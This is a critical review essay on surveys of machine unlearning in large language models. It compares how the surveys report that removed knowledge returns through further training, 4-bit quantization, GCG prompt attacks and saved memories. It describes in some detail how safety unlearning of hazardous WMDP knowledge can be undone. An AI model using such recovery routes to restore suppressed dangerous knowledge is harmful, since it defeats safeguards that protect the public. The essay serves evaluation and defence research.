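Quantization recovered nothing from either model on WMDP. On the books, NPO's unlearning looked almost perfect at full precision, but after quantization the model regained most of what a compressed model could be expected to know. However, the retrained model that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 24.1 on questions about the books at 4 bits, so knowledge of the books may not explain all of the 30.3 score.

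When RMU's model was quantized to 4 bits, its score on the books fell, but its score on retained material also fell by more than half. These drops reflect damage from compression and are little evidence of whether the forgetting was secure. In Zhang and colleagues' test, by contrast, the RMU model reproduced more of the books after quantization. They measured word-for-word recall, and their model had lost its retained knowledge before compression, so the two results need not conflict. A single grade for RMU's robustness would hide both the compression damage and the differences between the tests.

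### The grades beside the measurements

The table below sets the May grades beside the two comparisons. Gradient ascent appears through its relatives, because neither comparison tested the plain method.

| Group | Grade in May 2025 | Forgetting score on TOFU | Training on forgotten WMDP text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | High | 0.97 (GradDiff) | More resistant than RMU and its relatives |
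| Locate-then-unlearn | High | Not tested | Not tested |
| Representation engineering | Medium | 0.47 (RMU) | Less resistant |
| Input/output methods | Low | Not tested | Not tested |

The ranking of gradient ascent and representation engineering holds in both columns. It does not hold for training on unrelated text, at least between NPO and RMU, or for the overall balance between forgetting and usefulness. Even where the ranking holds, a method can resist relearning better than RMU and still lose most of its effect, as gradient ascent did in Hu and colleagues' experiments and on Yi-6B after 100 removal requests.

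The best evidence for locate-then-unlearn methods comes from experiments by Xu, Yue and colleagues, in which WAGLE came closest to resisting recovery. Geng and colleagues place WAGLE in this group, but it is only one of the group's methods. Xu, Yue and colleagues first published their results in May 2025, so the grade is very unlikely to have been based on them.

Geng and colleagues published their survey in March 2025, before *OpenUnlearning* (June) and *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (October), so they could not have used either comparison to see in detail how the order of methods changes. But the relearning and quantization experiments they cite had already reversed unlearning by gradient ascent, and the survey should have explained, at least briefly, why it still gave the method a high grade for robust forgetting.

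Engineers are the readers most likely to suffer from this. An engineer who picks gradient ascent for its high grade will probably add a retain loss to keep the model usable, and may then compress the model to 4 bits to save memory. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the targeted knowledge came back in a similar set-up.

### A larger survey with few figures

Qiu and colleagues posted their survey in October 2025. They criticize some older surveys for not covering the extensive research published after October 2024. That research includes the tampering attacks by Che and colleagues and the many relearning runs by Xu, Yue and colleagues. It gave Qiu and colleagues a much better basis for judging recovery than anyone had in March.

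Qiu and colleagues' overall judgement, that many methods merely suppress the surface expression of knowledge, is sounder than the May grades. They distinguish these from methods in which developers split the training data into parts, save copies of the model during training, and then restart from a copy that had not yet seen the data someone wants removed. They say that this gives verifiable guarantees, because the resulting model never trained on that data. They add that it can't help with a model that has already been trained in the usual way, which rules out most cases in which people want unlearning.

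Some of their other wording fits poorly with that judgement. In the background chapter, they describe unlearning as a defence that can "purge hazardous knowledge". When they introduce gradient ascent and NPO, they warn about damage to general ability, which they attribute largely to irrelevant words in the forget set, but they don't mention recovery. Yet they recommend their classification for choosing a method for a particular use, and a reader using it that way may read only the method's description.

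The survey discusses relearning in one paragraph but gives no figures, so a reader can't tell whether to expect a tenth of the knowledge to return or nearly all of it. It mentions quantization in one sentence, as a scalability problem. People do compress models mainly to run them at scale, but a reader who wants to know whether the knowledge is gone could easily miss the result there. The survey lists robust unlearning as a direction for future research, which is reasonable, although by October 2025 the lack of robustness was also a problem with methods already in use.

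The survey's goal of a model that no longer memorizes the forget set has a related weakness. According to Qiu and colleagues, memorization is most commonly defined as what a model can reproduce under specific prompts. Under that definition, a model that answers none of the prompts would meet the goal even if a few steps of further training brought the answers back. The goal therefore covers recovery by prompting better than recovery by other methods, unless a reader interprets "memorize" more broadly.

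The survey's tables list which studies use each benchmark and each measure of memorization, but none lists which studies ran recovery tests. In early 2024, Lynch and colleagues had counted the studies that ran such tests in a much smaller set of papers. Repeating that count for more than 180 papers would have taken little extra work once the tables existed, and readers would have learned how many of the reported successes had been tested for recovery.

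Qiu and colleagues usefully warn that an attack can be too strong for its success to show what the model remembered. The soft tokens that Chen, Xu and colleagues tested are an example. Someone who counted every successful attack as proof of surviving knowledge would wrongly conclude that even a perfectly retrained model still had that knowledge.

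## Reviews that separate removal from suppression, 2025 to 2026

A grade for robust forgetting is hard to interpret unless we know whether the method was meant to remove knowledge or only suppress it. In June 2025, Ren and colleagues based their whole classification on this difference. They observe that earlier surveys usually grouped methods by technique, which can put methods with quite different aims together.

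### Sorting methods by intention

The removal group contains gradient ascent, related methods such as NPO, and task arithmetic, which subtracts weight changes from the model. The suppression group is much larger. It includes RMU, refusal training, instructions added to the prompt, and the subtraction of a helper model's outputs. It also includes training on replacement answers, the technique behind the Harry Potter model, which both surveys from spring 2024 had described as effective removal.

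It is often unclear what a method's developers intended. Li and colleagues inferred from their probes that RMU does more than hide information, yet Ren and colleagues class it as suppression. Ren and colleagues seem to infer the intention mostly from the mechanism, but they make exceptions, such as classing pruning as suppression even though it deletes parts of a network. They also argue that training an adapter on a frozen model can't truly erase knowledge, whatever the loss, because the original weights stay the same. By that rule, gradient ascent would be removal when it changes all the weights and suppression when it trains an adapter.

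### Do the removal methods remove anything?

Ren and colleagues devote a full section to this question. They first note that no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes knowledge from language models, and that no direct experimental evidence supports the claim. They then describe experiments that suggest the knowledge is still there.

Three of these used prompts. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) found that a model unlearned with gradient ascent on TOFU could still answer correctly when prompted with only part of the question. Yuan and colleagues (2025) used GCG, the automated prompt search that Li and colleagues had tried on RMU, and recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge without access to the model's weights. To and Le (2025) also used GCG and found that larger models leaked more, and that task arithmetic was even more vulnerable than gradient ascent. The last result matters because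 task arithmetic is the only method in the removal group that isn't a form of gradient ascent.

The 54% is the section's only recovery figure, and it has no control model for comparison. Ren and colleagues warn that soft tokens can make a model produce text it never learned, but they don't ask whether an optimized prompt could do the same. The problem should be smaller for prompts, because a short string of ordinary tokens carries much less information than a soft token. Still, we can't tell how much of the 54% came from the model's earlier training.

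For further training, the survey cites two of the best-designed experiments, by Hu and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger, but gives no figures for either. Deeb and Roger's result would have been better evidence than the 54%, because the facts they tested did not appear in the extra training text. For internal states, the survey cites Hong and colleagues (2024), who put original weights and internal states back into unlearned models. They concluded that unlearning by fine-tuning mainly changes coefficients in the output layers and leaves the stored knowledge in place.

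Ren and colleagues mention quantization in one sentence near the end of the survey, in a list of practical gaps, saying that it may reduce the effectiveness of unlearning. This understates the evidence. They should have discussed the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which included a retrained model, in the section on whether removal works.

### A model that recognizes what it should have forgotten

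Ren and colleagues also argue that gradient ascent trains the model to treat the forgotten material as a signal to act ignorant.

Thaker and colleagues (2024) put a question about forgotten material and a question about retained material in the same prompt, and the unlearned model failed the retained question too. An earlier paper led by Ren examined the internal states behind this behaviour. It compared TOFU questions that the model had been trained to forget, questions it was meant to retain, and similar questions it had never seen. All three kinds come from the same synthetic source, so their states start out alike. After unlearning, the never-seen questions stayed close to the retained ones, while the forgotten questions formed a distant cluster. Models that scored better on forgetting tended to separate the forgotten questions further from the others.

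A model that had never trained on the forgotten authors should treat them like any other unfamiliar authors, so the distant cluster is good evidence that the unlearned model differs from a retrained one. It is weaker evidence that the model still has the answers, because unlearning itself trains on the forget set, and the model could learn to recognize those questions while losing the answers.

The loss function makes the explanation more plausible. Gradient ascent raises the model's error whenever a forgotten question appears in the prompt, even on ordinary words such as "the author of". The explanation also fits a finding by Chang and Lee (2025) that models keep more of their other abilities when the retained questions have the same sentence structure as the forgotten ones. Training on the retained questions can then repair the damage to the shared words.

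Ren and colleagues first write that gradient-based removal methods "may, in practice, only perform suppression", but later state flatly that gradient ascent does not truly remove knowledge. The cautious version fits the evidence better, because nobody can tell whether the knowledge was still there in the runs by Xu, Yue and colleagues that destroyed the model.

### A label that the evidence doesn't change

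Even after this argument, Ren and colleagues keep gradient ascent, NPO and task arithmetic in the removal group. Their classification table describes each method but doesn't show whether it achieves its aim. The term "removal-intended" is still accurate, and they are open about the problem, warning in the abstract that many removal methods may behave like suppression.

They also recommend the classification for choosing a method, which is a problem because a company that has to delete someone's data and reads only the table would probably choose gradient ascent. A column listing each method's recovery tests and their results would have prevented this. It would also have made the two groups look more alike, since experimenters have recovered knowledge after both gradient ascent and RMU.

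### Dangerous abilities from harmless knowledge

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (January 2025), Barez, Fu and colleagues distinguish the goal of removing particular data from that of controlling what a model can do. They conclude that unlearning suits the first goal much better than the second.

They discuss recovery by prompting, by reading internal states and by further training, including on small amounts of harmless, unrelated text. They cite work on supplied context but don't discuss it as a separate recovery route, and they leave out quantization, although the experiment by Zhang and colleagues dates from 2024. They give no recovery rates, but their table of methods lists a limitation for each one. For gradient ascent, the limitation is "unlearning failure and catastrophic collapse", and for RMU it is a lack of robustness to adversarial fine-tuning. In their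 view, methods that rely on fine-tuning or simple weight changes typically mask capabilities rather than eliminate them.

Their main argument would hold even if removal worked perfectly. A fact is a fairly specific target, but an ability such as writing a security exploit draws on many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless. A developer could delete every description of an exploit from a model, and the model might still derive one from general programming knowledge. Deleting that knowledge would ruin the model for legitimate programmers. It could also make the model less safe, because without knowledge of security flaws, it may fail to detect them in its own code.

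Barez and colleagues report no experiment in which an unlearned model rebuilt a dangerous ability this way, so it's unclear how large the risk is, though it presumably grows as models get better at reasoning. They also make a more speculative suggestion, without citing a source, that models might develop new chemical synthesis pathways that are harder to detect after unlearning.

Even a model retrained without any hazardous text might rebuild the dangerous material from general knowledge, which is a different problem from recovering removed knowledge. In that case, comparing an unlearned model with a control model would reveal no fault in the unlearning, so a method could pass every recovery test and still leave this risk in place. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend unlearning as one part of a wider set of safeguards, and call for other ways to control dangerous abilities.

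Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because a developer can identify the data to remove. But identifying the data doesn't make its removal more secure. TOFU's invented authors are clearly defined targets, and further training still brought back facts about them. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that existing checks offer only probabilistic guarantees, while the law treats data as either deleted or not.

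### When suppression is enough

Ren and colleagues argue that suppression can be enough, and can even take priority over removal, if the model no longer reproduces the target knowledge under expected conditions of use. The argument is strongest when people can reach the model only through the provider's interface, because they can't quantize its weights or train it on their own machines. The provider can also filter answers, limit repeated attempts and fix a leak soon after someone reports it.

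Suppression also handles repeated removal requests better. Ren and colleagues give the example of a method that reduces the model's usefulness by 3% with each request. After 20 requests, the model keeps only $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$ of its original usefulness. They see more promise in storing the forgotten material in a searchable database. When a prompt matches an entry, the system instructs the model to keep that material confidential, so a new request needs only a new entry. This might work well for copyrighted books, but it is an odd solution for someone who wants their personal data erased, because the provider has to keep a copy.

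The phrase "expected conditions of use" also leaves out anyone who is trying to get round the unlearning. All three prompt attacks in the survey could in principle work through an interface, and so could supplying context. Some interfaces also allow further training. Barez and colleagues point out that relearning threatens proprietary models too if customers can fine-tune them. The provider can run the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues suggest. If it also compresses the model to save money, it needs to test the compressed version that it serves.

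This defence mostly fails once a developer releases the weights. Anyone can then remove a filter, train the model further or compress it to 4 bits per weight, and the developer can't recall the copies. Some users will compress the model to fit it on their own computers, and may bring back suppressed knowledge without meaning to.

### What should count as unlearning

In June 2026, a position paper proposed to settle part of this confusion by restricting the term itself. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers overuse "machine unlearning" and should keep it for deleting the influence of a precisely specified forget set. The result must be close to a model retrained without that set:

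$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is the retrained one, $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over the models that each procedure can produce, and $\tau$ is the permitted difference. The distance can be measured on either weights or behaviour. Anything that does not meet this condition should have another name, such as suppression, editing or refusal.

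One of their reasons is that many requests to forget something don't specify a dataset. "Forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his novels or the films based on them. A model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France might still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Yoon and colleagues regard where to draw the boundary as a policy choice.

They also object that common tests reward refusal. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect forgetting score on word overlap, while a retrained model might answer some of the questions partly right. TOFU includes a retrained model for comparison, but they report that several later papers use the benchmark without it. They cite recovery by rewording, further training and quantization, as well as work on internal states, as evidence that a model that refuses to answer may still hold the knowledge, but they give no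 recovery rates.

Yoon and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that unlearning should remove any ability a model gained from the forget set if a model retrained without that set would lack it. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and later has to unlearn them. The model could refuse those exact problems and pass the usual tests, but keep the general skill it gained from them. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this with poisoned training examples, which teach a model bad behaviour. Yoon and colleagues report that existing unlearning methods often failed to remove that behaviour.

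The table compares their classification with the earlier one.

| Method | Ren and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO | Removal | Suppression of outputs |
| RMU | Suppression | Obfuscation of internal states |
| Training on replacement text | Suppression | Knowledge editing |
| Refusal training | Suppression | Refusal |
| Subtracting a helper model's outputs | Suppression | Intervention while the model answers |

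Both papers say they sort methods by intention, yet they disagree about gradient ascent, the oldest and simplest method. This suggests that intention is too uncertain to show readers what a method does. Yoon and colleagues propose a better safeguard, which would let a paper claim machine unlearning only if it compares the result with a retrained model or a clearly stated substitute. They ask for the same comparison in recovery tests, which would supply the control that many of the experiments lacked.

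The restriction is a drawback for anyone who mainly wants a fact kept secret. If a person's address also appears in a document outside the forget set, a retrained model may still reveal it, and so may a model that fully meets the definition. Yoon and colleagues accept this and treat strict secrecy as a separate goal. They also acknowledge that retraining a large model is often infeasible, in which case a developer could compare the unlearned model with a copy saved before training on the forget set, or call the work something other than unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would tolerate terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if each came with a definite guarantee.

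Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) share the complaint in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, but propose almost the opposite names. They call deleting a particular forget set "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only examples of it. They describe the proposal by Yoon and colleagues as similar in motivation but different in perspective, and don't argue against it. They treat the difference between deleting and suppressing knowledge as outside their scope.

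Their definition is still a reason to doubt that removing a concept is purely a matter of policy, because it uses a model trained without any example of the concept as the standard for comparison. Yoon and colleagues could reply that someone still has to decide which examples count, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that listing them all may be impossible in practice.

The right control model for a recovery test depends on which of the two goals the developer has. Suppose a model is trained on 1,100 documents about a virus, and its developer puts 100 of them in the forget set. After unlearning, further training brings back facts that also appear in the other 1,000. If the goal was to delete the 100 documents, the method may not have failed, because a model trained without them could have learned the same facts from the rest. The control should be a model trained without those 100.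 If the goal was to remove knowledge of the virus, the method has failed, and the control should be a model trained without any of the 1,100.

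## The surveys of 2026

By January 2026, the best-known relearning and quantization experiments had been public for more than a year, so new surveys should have covered them. Four surveys from 2026 treat them very differently. Lizzo and Heck (2026) give recovery one paragraph in *Unlearning in LLMs*. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) devote much of a chapter to it in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a March preprint without peer review. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues organize *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* around whether unlearning removes knowledge or only stops the model from expressing it. Xu and colleagues went furthest, proposing rules for testing recovery in September.

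### From one paragraph to a chapter

Lizzo and Heck put recovery last in a list of six open problems. They write that "even if forgetting succeeds", the knowledge may return through fine-tuning, prompts or adversarial extraction. This wording treats recovery as something that happens after successful unlearning, but recovery is usually evidence that the unlearning didn't remove the knowledge. They give no figures and two examples, an attack on models that also process images and an attack that adds noise to get round the forgetting. Elsewhere they mention a benchmark with relearning tests and acknowledge that existing tests can't ensure that removed data is unrecoverable. They don't mention quantization.

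Tu and colleagues organize their survey around four practical problems. One is completeness, meaning that the knowledge is gone from the model and not merely unexpressed. Their chapter on completeness covers all five recovery routes and gives two figures. Che and colleagues needed fewer than 50 steps of training a small adapter to bring back removed information, and a quantization experiment by Zhang and colleagues supposedly restored "up to 83%" of the forgotten knowledge.

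The 83% is an average, so "up to" makes a typical result look like the worst case. The figure also includes the 21% of the knowledge that the models had never lost. If we ignore the slightly different baselines, 4-bit storage brought back 62 of the 79 lost points, or about 78%, which is only a small correction.

One of the three research questions in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* is how well unlearning withstands relearning, jailbreaks, membership inference and attacks on the model's input vectors. Shankar and colleagues assign this question to their chapter on methods, where someone choosing a method is most likely to see the answer. The question doesn't include quantization, which is odd for a survey about security, since users often compress models this way without meaning any harm.

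Xu and colleagues discuss recovery in their chapters on methods, verification and the overall evidence. They name prompting, repeated sampling, probes of internal states, relearning and quantization. They also discuss supplied context, mostly as something a user may be allowed to provide. But they never report how much knowledge was recovered in any experiment on a model's weights.

### Methods that still sound successful

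Lizzo and Heck write that the technique behind the Harry Potter model "effectively erases" the original associations. Both surveys from spring 2024 had said much the same, but by 2026 the tests by Lynch and colleagues that contradicted this claim were almost two years old. Lizzo and Heck warn that filters and special prompts leave the knowledge in the model, where fine-tuning or clever prompts may recover it. Because this warning is about methods that leave the weights unchanged, a reader could easily conclude that knowledge can't be recovered after methods that change the weights.

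They also rank methods on TOFU, and their own method, UNLEARN, comes first. It identifies the directions in the weights that serve a task, keeps those shared with retained tasks, and removes the rest. In their comparison, gradient ascent fails the forgetting test for every size of forget set. NPO passes, but the model becomes less useful as the forget set grows. UNLEARN passes and leaves the model almost as useful as before. They don't report testing any of the models with further training, compression or prompt attacks, so the ranking doesn't show whether the removed knowledge can be recovered.

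Their account of the forgetting test repeats a mistake from the March 2025 survey by Geng and colleagues by describing the p-value as comparing the unlearned model with the *original* one, then treating a high value as strong forgetting. They probably meant the retrained model and calculated the scores correctly, but a newcomer relying on this description would interpret the test's results backwards.

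In a table, Tu and colleagues credit RMU and a later variant with "high robustness against adversarial jailbreak attacks", citing only the two papers that introduced these methods. Li and colleagues tested their automated prompt attack on RMU with just two questions, and Fan and colleagues later found that relatives of gradient ascent resisted jailbreaks better than RMU did. The limitations that Tu and colleagues list for RMU concern its settings and its weaker effect in deeper layers. They leave out relearning, probably because the table is in their chapter on lost performance and they cover relearning in the next chapter. A reader who consults only the table would not learn that RMU is easy to undo.

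The chapter on methods by Xu and colleagues is more careful, but it still repeats the gains that developers report without giving figures for recovery. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits internal states into simpler features, to find and edit the weights tied to a concept. Xu and colleagues report that PISCES resisted relearning better than the methods its developers compared it with, but they don't say how much of the removed knowledge came back. They do explain where it could fail, for instance if the autoencoder misses a relevant feature.

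The exact figures given for ReGLU cover only forgetting. The method trains a small set of extra weights and steers the changes away from directions that the retained material uses. It lowered Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for VILA, a rival method, and kept at least 95% of the model's MMLU score. Its WMDP accuracy is still ten points above guessing. Both methods were measured before any attack, so the results don't show whether ReGLU's three-point advantage would survive even a short relearning run.

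Xu and colleagues also list a main limitation for each of seven methods. For NPO it is the balance with the retain loss, and for RMU it is how much the retained data covers. None of the seven listed limitations is that removed knowledge can be recovered. Barez and colleagues handled this better in January 2025 by listing RMU's weakness against adversarial fine-tuning beside the method.

### Definitions that a suppressed model can meet

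Tu and colleagues explain clearly that a model's answers can't distinguish erased knowledge from suppressed knowledge. Yet their own definition of exact unlearning looks only at answers:

$$\text{Dist}\big(F(D_f;\theta_u),\,F(D_f;\theta_r)\big)=0$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of a model's outputs, $D_f$ is the forget set, $\theta_u$ are the unlearned weights and $\theta_r$ are the retrained model's weights. Suppose a method teaches a model to imitate the retrained model's answers to every forgotten question, but leaves the original knowledge in its weights. The distance would be zero, but a little further training might still restore all of that knowledge. Tu and colleagues also credit benchmarks such as TOFU with metrics that "rigorously certify data removal", although two chapters earlier they wrote that current metrics can't do so.

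Shankar and colleagues avoid this problem with three levels of forgetting. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the answer. In representation-level attenuation, the traces in its internal states are also weaker. True forgetting requires equivalence to a model retrained without the data. They then match each threat to the lowest level that gives a meaningful defence:

- suppression for copyrighted text;
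- attenuation for memorized personal data and for false associations;
- true forgetting for hazardous knowledge and for backdoors, which are harmful responses that an attacker has planted in the training data.

The bluntest of the four surveys concludes that no method it reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting, so none is good enough for the two most dangerous threats. This conclusion is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on unlearning at all. But no finite test can establish that an unlearned model is equivalent to a retrained one, so the evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody has shown true forgetting.

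Shankar and colleagues' lower two levels look too lenient. They list relearning among the attacks on personal data but consider attenuation a sufficient defence. Yet they also report that ten unrelated training examples undid most of the effect of RMU, which works on internal states. For copyrighted text, they consider suppression enough under standard conditions, but Zhang and colleagues made several unlearned models recite Harry Potter again just by storing each weight in 4 bits.

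Their classification of attackers is also confusing. They assign relearning to a "gray-box" attacker, who knows a model's design but lacks full access, and call this the most relevant case for open models. But anyone who downloads an open model has its weights and therefore full access. The gray-box label fits better when a company keeps its model's weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model.

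### Six kinds of evidence

Xu and colleagues approach the problem from the evidence, and ask what a set of tests allows a developer to claim. They divide the evidence into six dimensions. Suppose that someone has asked a company to remove her home address from its chatbot:

- *efficacy* is how far the chatbot has stopped revealing or using the address;
- *specificity* is whether it has kept unrelated facts, such as other addresses in her street;
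- *utility* is whether it still does its ordinary work well;
- *robustness* is whether the address stays hidden from people who try to recover it;
- *persistence* is whether it stays hidden after later updates and conversations;
- *completeness* is whether the tests covered every place the address could be, including saved summaries and backup copies.

Most recovery experiments test robustness, but the same operation can also test persistence if it is a routine part of running a model. For example, compressing the chatbot tests persistence if the company does it next month and repeats the test, but it is an attack, and so a test of robustness, if an outsider compresses a copy to see what comes out.

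Xu and colleagues then set a condition for success. Let $V_{p,a,h}$ be how much of the target remains along path $p$ (say, the model's own answers or a stored summary), under attack $a$, at time $h$ after the removal. Let $Q_h$ be the retained ability and $D_h$ the unwanted change to other knowledge. A removal passes only if

$$\max_{p,a,h}\left(V_{p,a,h}-\epsilon_p\right)\le 0,\qquad \min_h Q_h\ge\eta_r,\qquad \max_h D_h\le\kappa_r$$

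where the maxima and the minimum run over every path, attack and time on the declared lists. The thresholds $\epsilon_p$, $\eta_r$ and $\kappa_r$ have to be fixed before the test. A single successful attack is enough for a failure, so a good average can't hide it.

The condition's weak point is the list of attacks. RMU would fail if the list included further training, but might pass if it contained only a few prompts. A company that keeps its weights private might have a good reason to use the shorter list. Xu and colleagues don't allow developers to drop a component of the system because it failed, but a developer could still choose weak attacks from the start. Meeting the condition therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the list.

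### A filled circle is not a pass

The most misleading part of the survey is a table that applies the six dimensions to nine studies. A filled circle means that the study ran a dedicated test, a half-filled circle means a partial test or a rough substitute, and an empty circle means that Xu and colleagues found no qualifying test. A recovery experiment earns a filled circle for robustness even if it recovers the knowledge. The table below shows some of these marks for two of the studies next to the results.

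| Study and dimension | Circle | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP and RMU, robustness | Filled | Further training, among others | Hazardous knowledge could be restored |
| WMDP and RMU, persistence | Half | Cybersecurity questions again after training on the forget text | The same experiment |
| OpenUnlearning, robustness | Filled | Relearning and 4-bit storage | Unlearned models relearned faster than the control on most measures |
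| OpenUnlearning, persistence | Half | Scores before and after the same two changes | The same experiments |
| Both, completeness | Empty | None found | – |

The filled circle for RMU in the "Robustness" column stands partly for an experiment whose outcome Li and colleagues described as a limitation of their method. A reader would naturally but wrongly take the circle to mean that RMU is robust. OpenUnlearning used its recovery tests to judge measures of forgetting, so its mark doesn't rate any method either.

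At a glance, the marks can make the wrong study look better. Suppose one team briefly retrains its model, recovers 95% of the removed knowledge and reports the result, while another team never runs the test. The first team gets a filled circle and the second an empty one. The circles fairly record who ran the test, but they don't show whose method is better.

Xu and colleagues state in the text that the marks describe tests and not successful removal, and the key under the table is accurate. Still, people copy tables into slides and other surveys without the text around them. Xu and colleagues had a simple remedy in their own framework, which separates the share of paths that somebody tested from the share that passed:

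$$\text{Cov}_{\text{test}}=\frac{\sum_p w_p z_p}{\sum_p w_p},\qquad \text{Cov}_{\text{pass}}=\frac{\sum_p w_p z_p b_p}{\sum_p w_p}$$

The weight $w_p$ is the importance of a path, $z_p$ is 1 if someone completed the tests on it, and $b_p$ is 1 if what remained of the target stayed below the threshold. If a developer lists four equally important paths, tests three and passes on one, test coverage is 75% but pass coverage is 25%. The table of circles shows something like test coverage. A second mark for the outcome would have removed most of the ambiguity.

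The choice of studies is also strange for a survey that emphasizes recovery so heavily. Five of the nine studies in the table concern ordinary language models, and only one of these, *Leak@k*, is mainly a recovery experiment. The table omits the relearning experiments by Hu and colleagues and the quantization experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which would have shown readers what a well-controlled test looks like.

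### Rules for a recovery test

Xu and colleagues conclude that recovery tests "can overturn apparent success", and make this one of three findings that recur across the literature. They add that a test can also produce false positives, so two evaluations may disagree because one missed surviving knowledge or because the other created the answer. Their rules for recovery tests are meant to separate these cases:

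- try the same attack on text that the model never learned;
- put a reference model through the same further training or compression;
- check whether relearning works through a shared topic or only through similar sentence structure;
- measure retained ability again after the change, if the claim is that the model is still useful;
- begin each attack from the same unlearned model, so that one change doesn't affect the next test;
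- state the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the reference model.

Several earlier experiments would have been easier to interpret if they had followed these rules. Following the first would have exposed the problem with soft tokens. Zhang and colleagues followed the second by also compressing a retrained model, but *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* did not include a retrained model for comparison in its relearning tests. Measuring retained ability would have shown whether Khan and Sohel's simulated 8-bit models still worked.

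Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found, by varying the learning rate, that a weak attack can make almost any unlearning method look safe. If an evaluator reports that "relearning failed" without stating the attack's budget, readers can't tell whether the method was strong or the attack was weak.

Xu and colleagues' rule about separate attacks keeps an evaluator from attributing recovered knowledge to quantization when an earlier relearning run restored it. But real attackers can combine methods, as Zhang and colleagues did with compression and adversarial questions, so an evaluator should also test declared combinations. The rule allows this, because Xu and colleagues object only to one change silently affecting the next test.

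The rule about the reference model is the hardest to follow, because WMDP, unlike TOFU, doesn't come with one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that retraining is often infeasible but don't say what should replace it in a relearning test. Deeb and Roger's approach, in which the further training never covers the tested facts, seems the most practical substitute.

### When the knowledge comes back from outside

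Xu and colleagues also cover information stored outside the model's weights, which the other surveys discuss only briefly. Many chatbots now save memories of past conversations, search collections of documents and keep copies of earlier answers. If a developer removes an address from the weights, the chatbot may still find it in a saved summary. Xu and colleagues use the term "split forgetting" for cases where removal works in one place but another still exposes the information.

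The survey gives figures from a 2026 experiment in which Lei and colleagues put made-up secrets into 50 histories of conversations with a chatbot, then tried to extract them after deletion. Deleting only the raw conversations still left an extraction score of 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another, because the chatbot's summaries contained some of the secrets. Writing new summaries roughly halved these scores, and deleting everything brought them to zero in these tests. This evidence is unusually clean because the secrets were invented, so the models couldn't have learned them in their original training.

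A second experiment, by Wang and colleagues (2026), removed 100 medical questions from both a model and its memory. Searches of the memory then found none of the deleted items, but the model still answered 73.0% of those questions correctly. It may have answered many of them from general medical knowledge, since it scored 92.5% on other medical questions, so the result doesn't prove that the model retained the deleted items. Testing that would require a comparison with a model that had never seen the 100 questions.

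These results extend the problem beyond model weights more than they change what is known about weights. In the first experiment, the information was still in a file that nobody had deleted, and deleting it solved the problem. There is no equally simple fix for knowledge that may be spread across billions of weights.

### Searches, and the surveyors' own experiments

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that complete search queries, dated exports and screening counts are unavailable for their review, so nobody can reconstruct their searches or check how they might have missed a recovery experiment. They also don't claim that independent reviewers agreed on which studies to include.

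The search terms that Shankar and colleagues print would miss some of the most important recovery papers. In one large preprint archive, they searched for titles containing "unlearn" and either "LLM" or "large language model". Deeb and Roger's title contains only "language model", *Model Tampering Attacks* lacks "unlearn", and *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* doesn't mention language models. Shankar and colleagues also searched by hand and used a database that covers abstracts, so they could still find such papers, and they did find the last one. But a title search seems more likely to miss experiments that attack unlearning than papers that propose a new method.

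Xu and colleagues had produced some of the evidence themselves. Six of the survey's eleven authors were among the eight who wrote *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, and the two papers have the same first author. Unlearning had ruined some of their own models, which may explain why they pay so much attention to whether a model still works after an attack.

It doesn't explain why they make so little use of those results. They list *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* in their references, but they cite Hu and colleagues for relearning when they discuss recovery tests, and their own experiment has no row in the table of circles. They may have wanted to avoid promoting their own work, unlike Lizzo and Heck, whose own method came out best. The experiment would also have been an awkward example of good practice, because they retrained the damaged Yi-6B model on the forget set itself and, by the rules they later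 proposed, should have given a reference model the same training.

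## What the surveys put first, compared

Of the eight survey abstracts compared here, only the oldest, from March 2024, presents existing unlearning methods as effective. But only four mention that removed knowledge can return or that methods may merely suppress it, and three of those date from 2026. A newcomer reading the other four would learn what unlearning is for, but very little about how it fails.

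### From "effectiveness" to "none"

The abstract by Qu and colleagues is more favourable than their findings. In it they describe "showcasing the effectiveness of these approaches in removing specific data", but their own test had found leaks. They do name "insufficient data removal" as a hurdle, which comes close to admitting that knowledge may remain. In their summary they report "encouraging results", and they list a comprehensive evaluation of emerging techniques among their contributions, though they tested only one model, which other people had made.

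A month later, Xu was more guarded. In the abstract, Xu promises to reveal "the limitations of current unlearning techniques" but doesn't specify them. Xu also recommends careful evaluation "to avoid arbitrary forgetting", which seems to reflect more concern about removing too much than too little. The closing section calls for future methods that are "resilient against malicious attacks" but doesn't mention that attacks on existing methods had already succeeded.

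The three abstracts from 2025 describe unlearning in sharply different ways. Ren and colleagues write that many removal methods "may functionally behave like suppression". Li, Geng and colleagues describe unlearning as "a principled approach to removing the influence of undesirable data". In their contribution list they stress the difficulty of balancing forgetting against usefulness, and they don't mention recovery there or in their conclusion. Qiu and colleagues call unlearning a critical technique to "selectively erase specific knowledge". Their abstract includes the word "robustness" only in a list of things that researchers measure. Their contribution list names three challenges: the lack of a strict definition, effects that vary across languages and data, and the difficulty of using unlearning in practice.

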